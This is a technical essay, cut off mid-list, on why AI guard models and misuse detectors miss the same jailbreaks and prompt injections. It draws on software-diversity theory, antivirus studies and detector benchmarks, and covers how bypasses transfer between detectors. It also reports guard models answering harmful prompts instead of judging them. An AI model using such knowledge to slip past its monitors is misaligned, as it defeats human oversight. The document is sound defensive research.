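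Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth its drawbacks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diversity, but they had too little data to say whether other methods would have achieved more for the same effort. A company with five detector teams faces a similar problem to Boeing's on a smaller scale, because teams that never talk may each interpret the company's rules differently.

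### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen independently at random, each one's program fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Writing E for the average over all inputs, one program fails with probability *p* = E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²].

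The variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − *p*². Rearranging gives:

joint failure rate = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

A variance can't be negative, so two programs chosen this way fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input that can occur is equally hard. The variance corresponds to the correlation term in the joint-miss formula.

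Suppose 90 per cent of attacks are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and detectors of a certain type miss 1 per cent of the easy ones and 41 per cent of the hard ones. Their average miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. Multiplying 5 per cent by itself gives 0.25 per cent as the share of attacks that two such detectors would both miss. The actual share is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69 per cent, nearly seven times as high.

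The difference arises because hard attacks make up 82 per cent of those the first detector misses, but only 10 per cent of all attacks. The second detector therefore misses 34 per cent of the attacks that the first one misses, instead of 5 per cent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3, even though the detectors share no code or training data.

Adding more detectors of the same type helps less than it would if their misses were independent. The joint miss rate is 0.69 per cent with three detectors and 0.28 per cent with four, so it takes five to get below the 0.25 per cent expected from two independent ones. If 1 per cent of attacks were certain to fool every detector of this type, the joint miss rate could not fall below 1 per cent, however many were added.

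Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over the pairs that could have been chosen. A particular pair may do much better or worse, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, so the formula can't replace testing the two detectors a company plans to install.

### Making the difficulties differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes:

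E[θ_A θ_B] = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two detectors can miss the same attack less often than independence would predict. Suppose half of all attacks are jailbreaks and half are prompt injections. Detector A misses 1 per cent of the jailbreaks and 9 per cent of the injections, and detector B does the reverse. Each misses 5 per cent overall. If their misses are independent within each type, both will miss only 0.09 per cent of attacks, compared with 0.25 per cent if their misses were independent across the whole collection. Littlewood and Miller showed that joint failure rates below the independent rate are possible in theory. This is a reason to pair a guard model with something that works quite differently, such as text patterns or a probe, before considering a second guard model. Yang's results for AI agents fit this advice, since two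 language-model judges shared far more misses than a judge and a set of text-matching rules did.

Diversity may also decrease over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. A company that repairs all its detectors with the same list of known attacks could make them more alike too. Knight and Leveson thought that people who write test data are likely to overlook the same things as the programmers, so the company's testers may also miss the attacks its developers missed.

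### Combining antivirus engines

Antivirus software is closer to attack detection than flight control software is, because it has to recognise things people designed to do harm. For *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) collected 1,599 malicious files over 178 days with honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. They submitted each file to 32 antivirus engines through the VirusTotal website, then resubmitted it every day for 30 days. The engines were the parts of commercial and open-source products that recognise known malware by its distinctive features, called signatures.

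The best engine missed about 0.03 per cent of the files it checked, counting each day's check separately, but no engine caught every file every time. The hardest file got past 21 of the 32 engines at least once. Updates sometimes made detection worse, and one engine missed 586 files it had caught earlier. Gashi and colleagues suggest that vendors may have deleted some signatures because they caused false alarms.

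Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, used the same data to test every possible combination of engines under an any-block rule. They left out the six worst engines, because including such weak products would have exaggerated the benefit of adding others. The remaining 26 gave these results:

| Engines combined | Share of combinations that missed nothing |
|---|---|
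| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 24.6% |
| 3 | 52.0% |
| 5 | 86.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 100% |

Adding a second engine often helped a great deal, but how much depended on which engines were paired. Eighty of the 325 possible pairs missed nothing, while 131 missed between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Part of the benefit arose because vendors take different amounts of time to write a signature for new malware, and a computer with two engines is exposed only until the faster vendor has written one.

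These figures are probably too favorable to the combinations. Bishop and colleagues used only malicious files, so they couldn't measure how many false alarms 15 engines would produce together. Many of the files were variants of one another. Gashi and colleagues sorted 1,054 of them into just 81 families. VirusTotal also passes poorly detected files to the vendors, which improves detection but may make the engines more alike. Nobody had tailored the malware to get past a particular combination of engines, as an adaptive attacker would.

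### Shared blindness and shared breakdown

Cylance sold an antivirus product that classified files with a machine-learning model instead of signatures. In August 2019 the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, published a notice that versions from before 21 July that year could be bypassed. Researchers had found simple changes that made the product classify most known malicious files as harmless.

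The Cylance bypass is an early case of a learned detector failing across many threats. A signature covers one file or malware family, so evading it helps an attacker little against other signatures. Cylance's model scored every file the same way, and one kind of change worked on many kinds of malware. But the notice concerned only one vendor's product, so it doesn't show whether the bypass would have worked on other learned detectors or how common such bypasses are.

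On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from another security company, CrowdStrike, caused a different kind of joint failure, one with no attacker and no bypass. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers running the company's protection software, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Apple and Linux machines kept working because the update applied only to Windows.

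People cite both events as warnings about monoculture, but the two failures call for different precautions. Cylance's customers suffered from shared blindness, in which the detector runs normally but gives the same wrong answer everywhere, and nobody notices until someone finds the attacks by other means. CrowdStrike's customers suffered a shared breakdown, which everyone noticed immediately.

If a bad update stops a guard model from returning verdicts, the service must either refuse every request or let requests through unchecked. The company can reduce this risk by installing updates on a few servers first and keeping the previous version ready to restore. Neither precaution would help if both versions miss the same attacks. Catching those attacks would take a detector that makes different mistakes.

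### How far the comparison holds

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies well to attack detectors, because it requires only that some inputs be harder than others. If difficulty alone explained the misses that Yang's two language-model judges shared, the standard deviation of the chance of a miss across actions would have to be about 20 percentage points. That is plausible, but the judges may also have shared a weakness that other detectors lack, and the joint miss rate doesn't show which explanation is correct.

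Learned detectors may have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programs did. The students who wrote those programs shared a specification and some gaps in their mathematics, but each started from scratch. Two guard models may start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same examples, and even language models from different developers can make correlated errors. The experiments with programmers may therefore understate how often such detectors fail together.

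The rule for combining answers also differs. An N-version system fails when a majority of its programs fail, so it tolerates fewer misses than a set of detectors where any one can block, but one program's false alarm is less likely to change its output.

The largest difference is that Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, and attackers don't. Random tests can show that two detectors are likely to share failures, but not how long an attacker would take to find a shared failure.

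Repairing a guard model is also less certain than repairing conventional software. Knight and Leveson's team corrected all 45 faults that they detected in their programs. A guard model's developers usually have no faulty line of code to correct. They can retrain the model on examples of the bypass, but they must then check whether a reworded version still gets through and whether retraining has made the model worse at detecting anything else.

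## How well one general detector performs against several narrow ones

A company might accept a higher risk of joint failure if one general model caught many more attacks than its five narrow detectors. Which approach catches more depends on the kind of attack. In a large comparison from 2026, prompted language models did better on jailbreaks and dedicated detectors did better on prompt injection. The best systems of each type did about equally well on plainly worded harmful requests.

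Most published tests compare "specialised" products, which were trained or built to detect misuse, with ordinary language models given only a prompt. This differs slightly from the company's distinction between general and narrow detectors, because a specialised product isn't necessarily narrow. Meta's Llama Guard is specially trained, but it covers many kinds of harmful content, so a company that relied on it alone would still have one model checking everything.

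### The case for a general model

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presented BELLS, a benchmark that sorts prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether the request appears plainly or inside a jailbreak. A detector that has learned only what jailbreaks look like will miss a plain request for bomb-making instructions and block a harmless question phrased like a jailbreak.

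The team collected 990 plain prompts and made more than 5,000 disguised versions. They asked six general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, and ran the same prompts through five products: Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. Their main results table seems to have its two detection columns swapped, since their results by harm category fit the opposite labels. With the labels corrected, some of the results are:

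| System | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | False alarms | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.84 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.82 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.81 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.70 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.65 |

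All six general models outscored all five products. The best product, NeMo, also used a general model, sending the input to GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse takes general ability. They call this a "bitter lesson", AI researchers' term for the tendency of general methods with more computing power to overtake specialised ones.

The comparison disadvantages LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which were built to spot jailbreaks and injections, not plain requests for weapons. An accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, argues that a filter in real use has to handle every threat. That is a good reason not to rely on Prompt Guard alone, but a company with five detectors doesn't need any one of them to handle every threat. A fairer test would compare GPT-4 with LLM Guard and Llama Guard 4 together. Llama Guard 4, tested only on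 plain requests, caught about 63 per cent of them. If either detector could block a request, the pair would catch at least 80 per cent of the jailbreaks but still only about 63 per cent of the plain requests, well below GPT-4's 87 per cent.

The BELLS score gives a quarter of the weight to each of the two detection rates and half to avoiding false alarms on plain, benign prompts. A detector that never blocked anything would score 0.5, so LLM Guard's 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. The score also leaves out harmless requests written in jailbreak style. According to the post, most products classified everything in a jailbreak template as harmful, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

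None of the six general models, each from a different company, caught more than 30 per cent of the harmful requests for expert advice, while Lakera Guard caught 43 per cent. The models may simply have applied a different definition of harmful advice from the benchmark's. But a company that accepted the benchmark's definition could have replaced one general model with any of the other five and still missed at least 70 per cent of these requests.

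Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests they would classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classification and behaviour disagreed on about 30 per cent of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. So a second copy of the protected model, used only to classify requests, can stop some that the first copy would have answered.

### The case for narrow detectors

The narrow detectors with the best early results were very simple. In *MoJE*, Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) trained a separate "expert" on each of four collections of attacks. Each expert counts the words in a prompt and uses the counts to estimate the probability of an attack, which can be done on a single processor core. The system flags a prompt if any expert's estimate reaches 50 per cent. It caught 90 per cent of the attacks in the test, compared with 57 per cent for a Protect AI classifier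 and 36 per cent for the original Llama Guard.

MoJE had a large advantage on the original four collections because its experts had trained on other prompts from them. On three new collections, it caught 7 per cent of the attacks in one and none in the other two, while Llama Guard caught between 78 and 85 per cent in each. After Cornacchia and colleagues trained three more experts, one for each new collection, MoJE's rates rose to 94, 60 and 47 per cent. A team can add an expert without changing the others, but only after it has examples of the new attack.

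Dividing the work among several detectors made little difference to accuracy. Cornacchia and colleagues also trained a single word-counting classifier on all four collections at once, and it caught 89.9 per cent of attacks, while MoJE caught 90.4 per cent. MoJE's advantage over Llama Guard on familiar attacks therefore probably came more from its training data than from having several detectors.

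Datta and Rajasekar, of the security company Javelin, wanted a detector to distinguish jailbreaks, prompt injections and merely toxic text. Their most successful design, Raudra, has one shared network with separate final layers for jailbreaks and injections. On the company's own test set, Raudra was right 96.2 per cent of the time and took 38 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 91.3 per cent and 801 milliseconds for GPT-4o. Raudra missed 9 per cent of the attacks and GPT-4o missed 30 per cent, though GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms. The difference was larger on a small set of injections hidden in other material, where Raudra missed 13 per cent and GPT-4o missed 90 per cent.

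Datta and Rajasekar kept GPT-4o's prompt short to save time and didn't try to improve it, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. Most of their test sets don't distinguish jailbreaks from injections, so they scored both under one "malicious" label. The scores show that Raudra recognises attacks, but not how well it tells jailbreaks from injections. Results for their other designs varied widely between test sets. One design correctly classified 98.8 per cent of prompts in a public set and 28.1 per cent in Javelin's own.

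Protect AI's *Specialized Models Beat Single LLMs for AI Security* (2025) argues for narrow detectors, which the company sells. It argues that each detector can have its own threshold, whereas a single model has to compromise between threats. It also claims that engineers can retrain a small model quickly when a new attack appears, without making the other detectors worse, and that if one model stops working, the rest still provide partial cover.

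The last of these points is about breakdowns, like the faulty CrowdStrike update. Having several small models does help with those, but that doesn't show that the models miss different attacks. Protect AI's accuracy figures are also weak evidence against large general models, because they compare its small classifier with a language model that has only 1.5 billion parameters. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.97, and the language model's was 0.81. Protect AI says it chose a small model for the comparison because larger ones are too slow and expensive for this work, and it accepts that models above 70 billion parameters may handle diverse threats better. The choice then depends on how much delay and expense a service can tolerate.

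### How the results had changed by 2026

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) later revised the bitter lesson. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and reported results separately for plain harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Blocking a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak counted as a false alarm. Each cell of the table gives the detection rate, followed by the false-alarm rate where the paper's main text reports one.

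| Threat | A leading specialised detector | A leading prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-8B: 94.9%, 0.0% | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5%, 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3%, 81.9% | GPT-5.2: 90.5%, 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard: 92.1%, 0.3% | None above 69.2% |

On plain harmful requests, the difference between the two leaders was not statistically significant, but specialised systems were typically about five times faster. This result favours a trained general detector over a prompted one, mainly because it is faster. It does not favour narrow detectors, because Qwen3Guard is a single guard model that covers every category of harm.

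On jailbreaks, the specialised detectors reacted to the form of a request more than to what it asked for, as they had in the first BELLS test. Each blocked more than a quarter of the harmless requests written in a jailbreak style. Prompted models had a median false-alarm rate of 14 per cent, against 50 per cent for the specialised detectors, and caught more attacks on three of the four test sets.

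The strongest evidence for a narrow detector now comes from prompt injection. PIGuard caught far more injections than any prompted general model, with almost no false alarms. The test wasn't entirely fair to the general models, because Waibl and colleagues had asked them to look for harm rather than injected instructions. An instruction to approve a candidate's CV isn't harmful, so a model checking for harm is unlikely to flag it. One of the two injection test sets has also been public since 2023, so some detectors may have been trained on it.

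Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger models did not reliably catch more attacks than their older or smaller relatives. The main improvement was fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 14 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 26 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, but the two caught nearly the same share of attacks. GPT-5.4 caught fewer attacks than GPT-5.2. Of 19 detectors, 17 caught less than half of the attacks that used one particular method of disguising text, and the other two also blocked most of the harmless prompts written the same way.

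For the company with five detectors, these results support using a general model for jailbreaks and weapons requests, and a dedicated detector for the documents that users upload. The results don't cover the company's malicious-code classifier or the patterns that detect leaked personal data in answers.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

A company that settles on a guard model still has to choose one, and the choice can matter as much as the design. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which they should have blocked 935. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B came first, with 85.3 per cent of its verdicts correct. Young then separated the 1,300 prompts that came from public datasets from 145 written for the study, and the order changed:

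| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmless requests not correctly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% |

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, which would rank IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first. But a model that does badly on familiar attacks has less accuracy to lose. With the two models that had the smallest drops, more than a third of harmless requests did not get through, which would make either very annoying to use.

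Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 38 per cent of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a detector that allowed everything would be right on 38 per cent of the first set and 7 per cent of the second. Estimates from Young's totals show how detection changed on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught about 90 per cent of the harmful public prompts and between 29 and 36 per cent of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22 per cent and between 19 and 27 per cent respectively, so its 26-point drop in overall accuracy is almost entirely due to the mix.

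It is unclear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse on new prompts. It may have been trained on the public prompts or learned their style, or the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and the sample of 145 is small.

Two of the guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6 per cent of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1 per cent. Some of these answers contained the harmful material the model should have blocked. Young suggests the models had reverted to their original training as chat assistants. A small classifier that outputs only a number can't fail this way.

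A service needs a rule for what to do when a guard model gives no verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked 49.9 per cent of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5 per cent. For the remaining 38 per cent or so, Young's software probably couldn't read a verdict in the model's answer. If so, a service that blocks prompts without a verdict would stop 87.5 per cent of harmful prompts with this model, and one that allows them would stop 49.9 per cent. Blocking them would also raise false alarms from about 26 to 34 per cent.

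### Security, cost and usefulness

To rank guardrails on several measures at once, Wang and colleagues tested 13 set-ups, each protecting the same small Llama model from nine kinds of attack. Without a guardrail, 23.7 per cent of attacks succeeded on average. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, had the lowest rate, 13.5 per cent, but it also used the most memory and caused one of the longest delays.

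Prompt Guard, a tiny classifier that let 60 per cent of attacks through, came first in Wang and colleagues' overall ranking, and the version of GuardReasoner that did best on security came last. Prompt Guard won because the ranking averages five measures, two of security and one each of delay, memory and false alarms, so delay and memory together count for as much as security. A company that has spare graphics processors, or that worries mostly about weapons requests, should reweight the measures before using the ranking.

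Prompt Guard's results also varied widely by type of attack, which its average doesn't show. It stopped every attack of two kinds but let through at least 94 per cent of the attacks of each of five other kinds. These gaps might not matter much if other detectors covered those five, but a company that bought Prompt Guard as its only detector because it topped the table would be exposed to nearly all attacks of those kinds.

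How much a guardrail adds also depends on the model it protects. When Llama Guard checked only the request, it let 70 per cent of attacks through and lowered the attack success rate by just one percentage point. Prompt Guard let nearly as many through, but it reduced the attack success rate to 16.3 per cent because it stopped more of the attacks that the Llama model would have answered. None of the set-ups worked well against an attack that adapted over several conversation turns.

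Context reduced false alarms for WildGuard, another guard model. It blocked more than 10 per cent of a set of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous when it read only the request, and fewer than 5 per cent when it also read the answer. But Wang and colleagues found that guardrails based on language models had only modest success at detecting prompt injection, which agrees with the later results for prompted models in BELLS-O.

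### How to compare detectors fairly

Detection rates mean little unless the false-alarm rates are equal. Lakera Guard caught more jailbreaks than GPT-5.2 in the BELLS-O test, but it also blocked 82 per cent of the harmless requests. Blocking 82 per cent of all prompts at random would catch 82 per cent of the attacks, so Lakera Guard was only 13 points better than chance. GPT-5.2 was 75 points better than chance. If a detector returns a score, a tester can adjust its threshold until it blocks the same share of harmless requests as another detector, then compare the attacks each one misses.

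False alarms add up across a set of narrow detectors. To compare the set fairly with a general model, the tester should limit the total number of harmless requests the set can block and apply the same limit to the general model.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. *AnchorRep* (2026) compared five judges on 200 harmful and 200 harmless exchanges. Llama Guard had the highest precision, at 85 per cent, and the lowest detection rate, at 56 per cent. It must therefore have flagged about 20 of the 200 harmless exchanges. If only one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, as might happen in an ordinary service, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

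Testers also need to check whether a detector's training overlaps with the test. Datta and Rajasekar list the attack tool Garak among their sources of training data, and Raudra then got a perfect F1 score on a test set made with Garak. A less obvious connection appeared in the first run of BELLS-O, where a small Mistral model caught a suspiciously high 97 per cent of harmful prompts, some of them written by another Mistral model. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model reword those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94 per cent, while the other detectors' scores barely changed. A company can protect itself by having people write prompts that no vendor has seen, and by keeping the proportion of harmless requests the same as in the old set.

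Even a fair comparison of average detection rates does not show whether failures are correlated, which matters most to someone who fears a single bypass. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard missed 5.1 per cent of plain harmful requests and gpt-oss-120b missed 6.5 per cent. Those two rates are consistent with anything from 0 to 5.1 per cent of the requests getting past both. A company also cannot tell from a 95 per cent detection rate whether the missed 5 per cent are unrelated or all use one trick that works in every category.

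In Young's data, at least seven of the ten guard models misclassified each of 291 prompts, most of them role-play jailbreaks and requests presented as research. If the models had erred independently on harmful prompts, at the rates Young measured, at least seven would have misclassified about 140. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this kind of excess in shared errors.

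## Why one bypass can defeat many detectors, and where this has been reported

Hard inputs explain some of the mistakes that Young's ten guard models shared. Detectors can also fail together because their makers used the same parts. A company can address only the second cause, by choosing detectors that have less in common.

### What detectors can have in common

If the company buys a second guard model from another supplier as a backup, the two models may still overlap in ways that neither supplier's marketing mentions.

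Two guard models may start from the same base model. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so a supplier may take a published one, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and fine-tune it to judge text. Fine-tuning teaches the model a new task but won't fill every gap left by its original training. If the base model never learned that a certain trade name refers to a toxic chemical, both guard models may classify a question about buying it as ordinary shopping.

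Guard models built on different base models may still share training data. Public collections of jailbreaks are easy to obtain, and two suppliers that rely on them will cover the same known attacks and lack examples of the same new ones. If training data explains why Qwen3Guard did much worse on Young's new prompts than on public ones, a backup trained on the same data could well miss the same new prompts.

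Developers can also use a large language model to label training examples as safe or unsafe. If the model wrongly labels one kind of disguised request as safe, every detector trained on those labels will learn the same mistake. The error is hard to find if developers use the same model to label their test set, because the detectors' wrong answers will then match the test labels and count as correct.

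Two guard models can also apply the same policy. Suppose a company's privacy policy bans answers containing phone numbers and addresses but omits dates of birth by oversight. Both guard models will let through an answer full of customers' birth dates. Replacing either model wouldn't help, because both applied the policy correctly.

Before any detector reads an input, other software prepares it, for example by extracting text from uploaded files and shortening long documents. If that software cuts documents off after 50 pages but the protected model receives the full text, an instruction on page 51 will get past every detector, however good.

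Two products from one supplier are likely to share several of these parts. The same staff may also decide which threats both products should cover and write the tests for both, so a threat they overlook will be missing from both.

Detectors can also depend on the protected model. A probe reads that model's activations, so if a harmful request leaves no trace in them, every probe on that model lacks the information needed to detect it. A guard model that shares a base with the protected model may misinterpret a harmful request in the same way that leads the protected model to answer it. A small backup detector may have different blind spots from the guard model and still be a poor choice because it has too many. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, warns that attackers may be able to communicate with a capable model in ways that a weaker monitoring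 model can't follow.

Buying from a second supplier removes the shared supplier, but that is the only one of these overlaps it is certain to remove. The company would use its own policy and input software with every brand it bought, and the brands may be fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The company can ask each supplier which base model it used, where its training examples came from and who or what labelled them. If a supplier won't say, the company should test the two products together before treating them as independent.

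### How often different models make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 measured shared errors across many language models. They used exam-style questions instead of attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

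| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since exam writers include wrong answers meant to be tempting. But tempting answers don't explain why some pairs agreed so much more often than others.

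The most striking pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22 per cent of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Two of Meta's Llama models, which do have a known connection, agreed slightly less often, at 97 per cent. Palmyra would have provided almost no independent check on text-unicorn's answers, even though a different company made it.

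Kim and colleagues estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer added 6.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60 per cent of their shared errors. The estimates imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74 per cent. So a company that picks the two most accurate models from different developers may still get a pair that usually agree when both are wrong.

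Part of the effect of accuracy may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. If the key is wrong on a question, the best models will all give the right answer and all be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. An applicant whom all 20 firms reject is like an attack that all 20 detectors miss. The comparison is rough because some applicants are unsuitable and every firm should reject them.

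None of these percentages can be used in the joint-miss formula. Kim and colleagues measured how alike the models' errors were when both were wrong, but a company also needs to know how often both are wrong. Two models can get the same exam question wrong in different ways, whereas two detectors that both miss an attack have always made the same mistake, because the only wrong answer is to allow it.

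Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that can be applied to detectors. They called it CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and 1 is the highest possible score. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency, in which two detectors agree when they are both right or both wrong.

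For example, the two language-model judges that Yang tested on dangerous actions agreed on about 89 per cent of them, while independent judges with the same miss rates would have agreed on about 81 per cent. Their score is therefore about 0.43. This equals their ρ, as it does for any two detectors with equal miss rates.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on two separate sets of questions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind a company would use as a prompted judge. Goel and colleagues add that a different architecture may not be enough to make models diverse.

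They also had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that were similar to it. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent against the Qwen model's 41. Differences in accuracy didn't explain the judges' preference for similar models.

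This is a warning for anyone who uses a model closely related to the protected one to check its answers or label training data. But Mariaccia and colleagues' results showed that a judge with the same factual errors as a model doesn't necessarily share its failures to refuse.

Goel and colleagues took their 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be. The studies still give good reason to expect that two guard models built on strong language models will miss more of the same attacks than they would if their errors were independent, but they don't support an estimate of how many more.

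### How an attack carries over from one model to another

Transfer happens when an attack made against one system also works on another. The theory comes mainly from research on image classifiers, where an attacker changes a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *TRS* (2021) gives mathematical limits on how likely such an attack is to transfer between two models, based on the models' gradients and smoothness.

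A detector's gradient at a given input shows how its score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A detector is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the input changes. The constant β limits how quickly the gradient can change, so a small β means a smooth detector.

A simpler calculation than the one in *TRS* shows why both matter. Suppose an attacker changes an input by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers detector A's score fastest. If *g* is the length of detector B's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients, the fall in B's score lies between these limits:

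ε*g* cos θ − ½βε² and ε*g* cos θ + ½βε²

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each detector blocks any input that scores above 0, and both score an attack at 0.3. Let ε be 0.5 and *g* be 1.

| | Similar gradients (cos θ = 0.8) | Different gradients (cos θ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth detector B (β = 0.2) | Score falls by 0.375 to 0.425, so B allows the attack | Score falls by 0.075 to 0.125, so B blocks it |
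| Less smooth detector B (β = 4) | Score could rise by 0.1 or fall by 0.9 | Score could rise by 0.4 or fall by 0.6 |

When detector B is smooth, whether a bypass of detector A transfers to it depends on how similar the two detectors' gradients are. When B isn't smooth, its score can rise or fall. Smoothness makes transfer likelier only when the gradients are similar, a condition that summaries of the theory sometimes omit. If the gradients differ, smoothness protects B.

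For this reason, *TRS* recommends training a group of models to be smooth and to have different gradients. The method scores each model on its own errors and adds a penalty averaged over every pair of models. Five models make ten pairs, so the computation grows quickly as the group gets larger.

The theory is much less informative about text. It deals with small changes to an input, such as making a pixel 1 per cent brighter, but an attacker can't change a word by a small fraction, and replacing several sentences is a large change. Two guard models may also split text into different units, which leaves no common set of inputs on which to compare their gradients. Even when they can be compared, the limits depend on β, which is very hard to estimate usefully for a large language model.

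Two guard models with different gradients can still share a bypass. If both enforced a company privacy policy that omitted dates of birth, both would let them through, even if the models had nothing else in common. The theory supports choosing detectors that work differently, but it can't be used to predict how often a jailbreak for one guard model will work on another.

### Three meanings of "universal"

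News that someone has found a universal jailbreak can mean three things, which have different consequences for the company:

- **Universal across requests:** one technique gets a system to answer many different harmful requests. With a single guard model, this is the failure across threats that the company fears.
- **Universal across detectors:** one technique gets past several detectors. This would defeat the backup guard model as well as the original.
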